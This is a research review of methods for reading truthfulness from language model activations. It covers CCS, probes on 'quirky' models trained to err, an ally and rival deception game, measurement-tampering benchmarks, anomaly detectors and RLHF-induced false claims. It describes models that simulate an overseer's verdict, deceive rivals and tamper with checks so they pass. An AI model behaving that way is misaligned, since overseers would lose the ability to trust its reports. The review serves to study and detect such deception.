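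That result covers only the situations in which the evaluator's feedback is correct. In other situations, the agent may be an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. For example, if an evaluator is predictably wrong on 5% of questions, an agent that always gives the true answer earns the reward on 95% of them, while an evaluation simulator earns it on all of them.

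Perfect feedback during training doesn't remove the risk. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The agent can do equally well by predicting whether the code works or by predicting what the engineer would say, until it meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Their main theorem covers any evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator, which predicts the evaluator's judgment instead of the truth.

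The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is, and real training methods tend to find some solutions more readily than others. The theorem also covers only feedback based on the agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internals as future work. Truth classifiers are one way to provide it. But a developer who fits the classifier to trusted examples faces the same ambiguity, so what the classifier learns depends on which property the fitting procedure happens to favour.

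### What label-free methods find

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) seems to avoid the ambiguity because it relies on consistency between "Yes" and "No" instead of truth labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition fits any yes–no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

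(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))² = (h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the lowest possible loss. The property could be anything, such as whether the question has an even number of letters.

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such property from the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what label-free methods find in practice. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The classifiers' accuracy fell to 50%. The top principal component and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the CCS classifiers, which differed only in their random starting points.

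Opinions can have the same effect as random words. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the label-free classifiers predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the classifiers may simply have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice used.

A third experiment comes closer to the problem of systematic error. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Each prompt opened with worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text to be classified, so a classifier could not simply match her stated answer. Almost half of the CCS classifiers gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while CCS did well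 on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly remained correct about companies, so the result depends on the method and, for CCS, on the starting point.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. In the film reviews, Alice's view was random, so it disagreed with the correct label about half the time, and training on the correct labels could separate the two. The overseer is right about every trusted example, so training on those examples can't separate the overseer's view from the truth in the same way.

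### Fitting only where the model answers truthfully

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a classifier can go badly wrong when its training labels fit two properties equally well. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and always opposite with rivals.

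Jayabahu fitted one classifier to ally trials only and another to both kinds of trial, using the true bit as the label for both. The table gives their AUROC on rival trials, using final-layer activations. "Rewarded" models learned the game through reinforcement learning, while "instructed" models were only prompted to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted to allies only | Fitted to both |
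|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The scores that have an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth have an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because on rival trials that answer is always the opposite of the true bit. The low AUROC is therefore not evidence that training had erased or hidden the truth. The classifier fitted to both kinds of trial also shows that the truth was still readable, though some of its advantage may come from having about twice as many examples.

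Testing a classifier on more trusted examples would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several instructions to deceive rivals and compared two classifiers under one of them. Both were fitted only on ally trials, the first under that same instruction and the second under a different one. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, so a developer with only ally trials would have had no reason to prefer either. On the same rival trials, however, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

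### Labels record what people know

Even when the labels are right about the world, they may not match what the model represents. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which people can label false after checking a map. A model that has learned nothing about Bissau doesn't represent the statement as false, so a classifier has no such representation to detect. If the training set contains many such statements, the fitting procedure has to rely on whatever else predicts their labels.

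Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third label, "neither", for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. They train separate classifiers to recognise true, false and neither, then combine the three outputs into probabilities. Across 16 open models, they found that "neither" has its own signal and that falsehood is not simply the opposite of truth. Ordinary two-way classifiers often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. A developer using one to choose between answers could therefore mistake a model's lack of knowledge for a confident judgment.

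The third label helps with statements that no model could know, but not when a model has learned something false, because the "true" and "false" labels still come from people. The objection also matters less if the goal is truthful answers rather than an accurate record of the model's beliefs. A developer can choose trusted examples that the model very probably knows, as Marks and Tegmark did, so that labels and beliefs mostly agree. But this makes the trusted examples even easier, and so less like the questions overseers get wrong.

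### Reading an answer or computing it

A classifier might also work out the right answer itself from information in the activations that the model never turned into an answer. Its accuracy would then reflect what the classifier had learned from its labels, and might not extend to harder questions.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) examined this possibility using 800 three-digit addition problems, such as 327 + 471. The set was balanced between problems that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, got right and problems it got wrong. Several types of probe, applied to activations in the last few of the model's 26 layers, recovered the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time, about as often as they recovered the digit the model was going to output.

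To test whether the probes were doing the addition, Sun and colleagues looked for the two input numbers at layer 5, where small nonlinear probes recovered their digits with 88–100% accuracy. If such a probe could add the numbers itself, it should also have found the sum at layer 5, but the correct digit of the sum became readable only in much later layers. This suggests that the model does most of the addition, though the test isn't conclusive, because the inputs at layer 5 may be in a form that is easy to read but hard to add. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum rather than read a finished answer.

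A classifier could succeed in the main game by reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so Jayabahu also tests a stricter version in which the model must infer the bit. For instance, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and sets the bit to 1 if the first is shorter. Other prompts reverse the rule. A linear probe can't compute the bit from separate representations of which queue is shorter and which rule applies, because the effect of each depends on the other. In Gemma-2-9B, a classifier fitted to both ally and rival trials did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers, where the model had apparently combined the facts.

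But the direction that worked when the prompt stated the bit did not transfer to prompts that required an inference, where its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in a reward-trained model. An answer can also be readable from a model's activations without influencing the model's output. When Jayabahu added the direction to the activations of a Gemma model that always deceived rivals, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful.

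### Adding examples that separate the properties

Fitting the classifier to honest and deceptive examples together solves the problem in Jayabahu's game, but it requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying. It also separates truth only from the model's prescribed answer. To separate truth from the overseer's verdict, developers need examples where the overseer is wrong and somebody else knows the right answer.

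Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that other people would miss, and then label what happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, so training would reject it. However, a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick the operator might know. That reporter would fit all the labels and still miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to any human. This method therefore looks useful against misconceptions that some experts don't share, but much weaker where every available expert is wrong.

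*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model which standard applies. Developers would then ask for answers that satisfy an ideal evaluator. No such evaluator exists to provide training examples, so the method still relies on the model to generalise correctly.

### Preferring simple classifiers and early layers

If two classifiers fit the labels equally well, a developer could choose the simpler one. This favors a direct translator, which only needs to find a few concepts in the model, over a human simulator, which has to reproduce human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator becomes more complex as the model's concepts move further from human ones, while the human simulator does not. For linear probes, the translator may already have lost its advantage, because if the model represents what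 people believe along one direction and what is true along another, reading either takes a single weighted sum.

Another option is to use activations from early or middle layers, before the model's answer is determined. Results from Jayabahu's game offer some support. In the models where classifiers fitted only to ally trials failed at the final layer, the same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layer. Mallen and colleagues also found that middle layers usually reveal what a model represents as true rather than what it outputs. But in the reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC had already fallen to zero by layers 18 to 21 of 32, so a middle layer isn't always early enough.

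An early layer may also come before the model has worked out the answer. When Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit, classifiers fitted only to ally trials had an AUROC between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer tested, so choosing a different one of those layers would not have fixed them. The model played unreliably, deceiving rivals only 55% of the time, which may explain some of the failure.

A classifier that reads a model's early layers may still learn the overseer's verdict instead of the truth. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before working out whether it is. A reporter rewarded for answering early could therefore learn to report what people will believe.

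### Adding consistency conditions

Developers could add conditions to CCS, such as how truth behaves under "and" or "if", which would rule out arbitrary properties like whether a text contains the word "Banana". But Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps to predict text. Each set of views could be consistent enough to pass the same checks. Burns has argued that only a few features would pass, so developers could list them all and identify the model's own view, but the number that would pass is still unsettled.

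Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing answers across situations. Suppose two plans for the vault are almost identical, but a person could notice the tampering in only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering only in that case, which would look suspicious to someone who saw both answers. A reporter could avoid detection by keeping its false answers consistent, though this might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against such checks is far from conclusive.

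The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage.

### Inspecting the features a classifier uses

A person could also look inside a classifier and remove whatever it shouldn't be using. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method for cases where labels can't separate the intended property from an unintended one. The paper mentions desirable behaviour and overseer approval as one such pair. SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can recognise what many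 of these features mean. SHIFT estimates how strongly each feature affects the classifier's output, and a person then examines the most influential features and sets those irrelevant to the intended property to zero.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. They then measured accuracy on balanced data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender only about 50% of the time.

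| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and refitting | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With refitting, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, although the labels it used didn't show whether gender or profession mattered. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved the edits on the same task with dictionaries specialised for rare concepts. But it used balanced data instead of human judgment to choose which features to remove, so it didn't test whether people can recognise the right ones.

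Removing an overseer's misconceptions from a truth classifier would be harder than removing gender was in the SHIFT experiment. The language model in that experiment had only 70 million parameters, and its autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in activations unexplained, where an unwanted signal could remain. Gender features are also easy to recognise from the texts that activate them, whereas a feature for "true" and a feature for "widely believed" would be active on nearly the same texts and differ mainly on statements that people get wrong. Someone who shares the misconception could look at those statements and remove the wrong feature.

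## Training on checkable questions and testing on others

Developers fit truth classifiers to questions whose answers people can check, but they need them for questions whose answers people can't check. Those questions can be harder, so the model may represent their answers less clearly or in a different form. The model may also answer truthfully where overseers would catch a false answer, and untruthfully elsewhere. Researchers call these changes distribution shifts, and a useful classifier has to stay accurate when both occur together.

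Researchers cannot score a classifier on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they choose questions they can answer, withhold some of the answers while fitting the classifier, and then use the withheld answers to score it.

### Models that err when Bob is named

Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models to test both shifts together. They prepared 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight open models on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models. If the prompt contained the name Alice, they trained the model to give the correct answer. If it contained the name Bob, they trained it to follow a rule that is often wrong. Two of these rules were:

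| Task | Bob's rule | Example | Correct answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sum | The result is right if its first digit is one too high | 32 + 45 = 87 | False | True |
| Decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | They contradict if the other sentence contains a word such as "not" or "nobody" | "A man is asleep" and "A man is awake" | Contradict | Imply |

The rule about negation words copies a pattern that researchers had found in human-made collections of such sentence pairs. Bob's rules also give the right answer to some questions, much as an overseer's misconception does.

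Difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number for sums, on how small the city was for questions about cities, and on how badly a family of open models called Pythia did for the sentence pairs. The easiest quarter of each set counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts, using the correct answers as labels, and tested them on Bob's. As in Jayabahu's ally trials, a probe could fit these labels by tracking either the truth or the model's own answer, and its results on Bob's prompts show which it tracks. The best of the seven linear methods was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which joins the activations for a question's two possible answers into one vector before fitting the weights.

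### How much the probes recovered

An AUROC is hard to interpret here on its own, because Bob is sometimes right and the models don't know every answer. The study therefore measures the performance gap recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers and tested in Alice's prompts. A probe tested in Bob's prompts recovers 0% of the gap between them if it only predicts Bob's answers, and 100% if its AUROC matches the ceiling.

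On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe fitted only to Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75% because they used unrounded figures. When the probe trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty, so that only the name changed between training and testing, it recovered 89%.

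Both percentages come from averaging the AUROCs over models and datasets before taking the ratio. Averaging each dataset's ratio instead would give only 27% on Bob's hard questions, because a dataset with almost no gap can produce an extreme ratio. The table shows how much of the gap the best method recovered on nine of the datasets.

| Questions | Only the name changes | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
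|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | 92% | 92% |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 91% | 92% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | 98% | 86% |
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |
| School science | 77% | 40% |
| Capitals of regions | 110% | −103% |
| Authors of books | 154% | −276% |

The very low percentages for capitals and authors mean little because the floor and ceiling were so close together. For capitals, Bob takes the largest city in a region for its capital, and the models learned that rule poorly. The floor for hard questions was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so −103% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, slightly below the floor. For authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64.

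Subtraction is a real failure. The probe recovered 49% of the gap between the floor of 0.37 and the ceiling of 0.90, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. Most of the loss came from training on easy problems alone and little from the change of name, since a probe fitted to subtraction problems of every difficulty recovered 94%.

The activations contained more information about the correct answers than these probes recovered. Logistic regression trained on final-layer activations with correct labels for Bob's own prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. Training the models to err had therefore removed almost none of the information available to a linear probe, and these probes did worse because they had to be fitted to other examples.

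Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's. These probes did not switch to predicting the model's output either, which suggests that the models represented Bob's answers even when giving Alice's. A developer whose labels contain a systematic error could therefore end up with a classifier that reproduces the error even where the model answers correctly.

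### What helped and what hurt

In Bob's prompts, some probes from later layers switched to predicting what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used their Earliest Informative Layer rule to choose the probes whose recovery is reported above, although the floors and ceilings come from the final layer. Accuracy on Alice's easy questions poorly predicted which supervised probes would transfer, so a developer couldn't identify the ones that wouldn't by testing them on additional trusted examples.

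Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and the top principal component generalized more predictably. If they worked on Alice's easy questions, they generally worked on Bob's too, and they rarely switched to predicting the model's output. But they were less accurate to begin with, and each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions.

CCS and the principal component method don't need truth labels to find a direction, so in principle they could be trained on the hard questions themselves. But they did much worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the data, including Bob's prompts. Recovery fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the principal component, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". This may be because Bob's answers are as consistent between "Yes" and "No" as the correct ones, so his prompts give these methods another direction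 to find. These methods were useful because of the kind of direction they tended to find, and being able to use unlabelled questions didn't help them.

They also depended heavily on wording. CCS recovered 67% of the gap on Mistral 7B with one fixed question template but nothing with a mixture of ten or more, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every varied prompt ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52%.

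The type of fine-tuning also affects the results. Most of the quirky models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In a comparison that excluded the largest model, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% when all the weights were trained instead. A probe tested on LoRA models may therefore look somewhat better than it would on fully fine-tuned ones.

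Recovery rose with the capability of the base model, which is encouraging, but all eight models are small and old by present standards, and none could produce answers that a person would struggle to check. Six were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023.

The design also makes the truth easier to find than it might be in practice. Training on Alice's prompts taught the models to answer hard questions correctly, and overseers couldn't provide that training for questions beyond their ability. The name in the prompt also determined whether the model should answer correctly. A model trained by mistaken overseers might instead have a single way of answering that is wrong only where nobody can check, and Mallen and colleagues list this case among those their experiments don't cover.

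### Flagging answers instead of correcting them

An overseer who can't recover the right answer might still want to know when the model has stopped giving it. Anomaly detection attempts to detect this without any examples of bad behaviour. It learns what the model's activations look like on trusted examples and flags activations that differ.

Mallen and colleagues built a detector from the probes they already had. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the truth scores from every layer into a vector x. They computed the average μ of these vectors and the matrix Σ that records how the scores vary together, then measured how unusual a new question was by its Mahalanobis distance:

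√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose there are two layers, whose scores each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If both scores are 1, the distance is √(0.2 / 0.19), or about 1.03. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the distance is √(3.8 / 0.19), or about 4.47. The second distance is larger because the layers normally agree, even though neither score is unusual by itself. Such a disagreement would occur if a middle layer scored an answer as true and a late layer scored it as false.

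The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, having seen neither. Its average AUROC was about 0.95 with the best probes, and it was almost perfect on most datasets where the models had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob.

Much of that success may have come from the names. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for truthful answers and 16 for false ones. The detector was fitted on prompts with four of the truthful names, then tested on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve of the names for false answers. On Mistral 7B, the change made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and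 often much worse.

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Among those fitted only on trusted examples, the best had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the best detector for each arithmetic dataset was perfect, but the detectors averaged 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on film and product reviews. This is no better than guessing, although the model had learned Bob's errors on both.

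One detector, a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, was close to a truth classifier. Its average AUROC at telling Bob's prompts from Alice's was only 0.64 on Mistral. The comparison is a little unfair to truth classifiers, since the probe had to flag Bob's prompts even when Bob was right. The names Alice and Bob also don't explain the probes' earlier success at recovering correct answers, because those probes were trained only on Alice's prompts and had to separate true from false answers within them.

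### Measurements that can be faked

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied models that learned only to predict what an overseer would measure, whereas the quirky models learned the correct answers during fine-tuning. The paper's main example turns the diamond and vault of Christiano and colleagues into short Python programs. A "robber" and a "protector" each run some code, and three checks then report how shiny the vault's shiniest object is, how hard its hardest object is, and whether the printed description of its contents includes the word "Diamond". Code that removes the diamond can also replace the printing function with one that always prints "Diamond".

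Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the checks always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which all the checks sometimes pass even though the outcome is bad. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. The diamond data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. Roger and colleagues measure a classifier's AUROC at separating real positives from fake ones, so a classifier that only predicts whether the checks pass scores poorly.

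Four techniques did better than simple baselines on the diamond programs. One of them trains a probe to recognise cases where the checks disagree, which suggests that somebody interfered with some of them. It then looks for the same signs in cases where every check passed. This technique needs no labels for the untrusted outcomes. It was the best technique on stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, but it did far worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes.

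A probe fitted only to the trusted stories did worse than guessing. The trusted stories were simple. In many of the untrusted ones, the AI system made its money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like deceiving an auditor even when the profit is real. Apparently, some feature that predicted success in the trusted stories predicted failure in the untrusted ones.

The most realistic task was to decide whether a program that passes its tests is correct. The trusted examples were functions of four lines or fewer, and the rest were longer. No technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and a probe trained on correct labels, and even that probe did poorly. The model's limited ability was probably the reason. Its predictions of individual test results had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the checks in the diamond programs, so it may not have represented whether the functions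 worked. The models in these experiments had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and a stronger programming model could do better.

### Training on poor labels

Another approach is to fine-tune the model itself on the flawed labels, without a probe, in the hope that it will learn the task and ignore the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. They trained strong models on weaker models' labels, which were often less than 90% accurate, and found that the strong models could become more accurate than the labels. The measure called performance gap recovered is adapted from this work. If the weak model is 70% accurate, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, training on the weak labels has recovered half of the gap.

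The usual explanation is that a pretrained model already represents the right answers, so it needs only a few examples to start giving them, but it would have to learn the weak model's mistakes from scratch. Whether the method works therefore depends on the kind of error. The quirky models were slow to learn Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors and mostly kept answering correctly, but they readily learned to accept sums with the wrong first digit. A common misconception is likely to be easy to learn, since the model's training data already contains many texts that repeat it.

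If some correct labels are available at a price, a developer has to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a poor one at 10 cents, in an imaginary currency. The poor labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the poor labels and then on the correct ones, with two examples in every prompt, and looked for the best mixture at each budget:

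| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were poor |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 63% | All |
| $65 | 75% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 88% | None |

When the budget is small, training on many poor labels improves the model more than training on a few correct ones. At some point, more poor labels add almost nothing, and the rest of the budget is better spent on correct labels. Once the budget covers enough correct labels to finish the training, poor labels are no longer useful. Adding a loss term that rewards confident answers, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had found helpful, made no clear difference in these experiments.

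Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad set of exam questions, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct examples reliably brought out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but either number brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct examples, though its earlier training may have prepared it for such questions. If this trend continues, a few dozen answers from a real expert could correct a capable model more cheaply than thousands from ordinary overseers. But Mallen and Belrose assume that someone can supply correct labels for the task itself, which nobody can do for some of the most important questions.

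### Larger models and harder tests

More recent work has tested parts of this on larger models, with mixed results. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.4% accuracy on quirky-model questions with Llama-3 70B, compared with 81.2% for CCS. This result deserves caution because the method uses the correct answer to each question to choose a direction in the activations, then pushes the model along that direction to obtain the answer. It could not be used that way on a question whose answer nobody knows. The paper also credits CCS to the quirky-model study, which tested the method but did not introduce it.

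*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides better evidence on the shift from truthful to untruthful contexts. In Llama-3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth scored above 0.95 on their own type and transferred well to the other four. They transferred to only some of the earlier tests of honesty, though a probe trained on all the data did well on everything. The model therefore contains a direction that works generally, but examples of one kind may not be enough to find it. Chat training seems to make this harder, since transfer between the five types and sycophantic lies was substantially better in base models, which lack that training, than in the chat versions.

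Probes can also detect some lies directly at this scale. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 on role-playing scenarios and caught 86.7% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. This makes it useful for flagging deception, but knowing that a response is deceptive doesn't always reveal the correct answer.

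Transfer from easy to hard questions remains disputed even for ordinary fine-tuning, partly because researchers measure difficulty in different ways. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes earlier studies that found easy training data almost as good as hard data for hard tests, and others that found hard data better. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that several reasonable measures of difficulty barely correlate with one another. Poulis and colleagues found that truth classifiers trained on simple facts did badly on the counting questions under all five prompt formats they tried, so a better prompt is unlikely to fix this.

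Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard tests make transfer look easier than it is. They trained an easy-to-hard probe only on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, then tested it against CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on harder material, using Llama 3.1 8B or 70B.

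In one test, the models judged pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The more a feature stands out to the model, the more it seems to interfere with finding the truth, and an overseer's opinion is the kind of feature that stands out.

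The same problem occurred with political statements, without any added text. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the methods' answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this.

The researchers also tested how well the methods could detect malicious sequences of computer commands when at least 99% of the training data were safe, as real data often would be. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on comparisons of numbers instead, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. In this test, training on number comparisons transferred well to a much harder question about computer security only in the larger model.

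Canavan and colleagues then tried joining the two approaches by adding the CCS loss on hard questions to the ordinary loss on easy ones, and by combining the scores of up to 256 probes. Both methods helped in some tests, but not reliably.

Their last test mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good classifier would give extreme scores to the solutions and scores near the middle to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but for every method that lacked correct labels for the task, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation. A developer who trusted only the most confident scores would still accept many verdicts on questions that have no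 correct answer.

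## What can still be read after a model has been trained to answer falsely

Suppose a model's overseers all believe that the usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F. The correct figure is 350°F, but after training on their judgments the model answers 450°F. At least four different internal states could produce that answer:

| State | How the model behaves | Truth scores to expect | Does this help an overseer? |
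|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual lie | Says 350°F to most people, but 450°F when the prompt suggests that the reader prefers it | 350°F high, 450°F low | Yes, the scores pick out the correct answer |
| Locked knowledge | Says 450°F by default, and 350°F only under some condition, such as a password in the prompt | 350°F high if the knowledge is active when the developer records the activations, otherwise uncertain | Sometimes |
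| Replaced belief | Treats 450°F as correct everywhere | 450°F high, 350°F low | No, the scores confirm the overseers' error |
| Ignorance | Says 450°F without having learned anything about baking | Neither answer clearly high or low | Only as a warning not to rely on the answer |

The overseers see the same answer in all four cases and think it is correct, so they have no obvious reason to investigate. Which case they face seems to depend a good deal on how training presented the false answer.

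### Training that changes what a model claims

Preference training can change a model's claims much more than its beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant whose prompt contains details of three products. A customer wants a feature such as 5G support, and the researchers controlled what the details said about that feature for the cheapest product. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction:

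| What the details said about the feature | Model claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's belief, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability p that it gave to the relevant answer. They then calculated how closely its claims followed p, using what they call the Bullshit Index:

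BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between p and the claims, with a claim of "true" counted as 1 and "false" as 0. Suppose a model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it claims that only the first two have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims that the third does too, r falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If a model reversed every claim, r would be −1 and the index would still be 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model was less committed to reporting the truth, and not much more confused about it.

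The experiment's measure of belief is an output of the model, so it could miss a lie that the model repeated in its multiple-choice answers. The facts were also in the prompt, where training couldn't erase them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RLHF can produce contextual lies, but weak evidence about what happens to knowledge stored in the model's weights.

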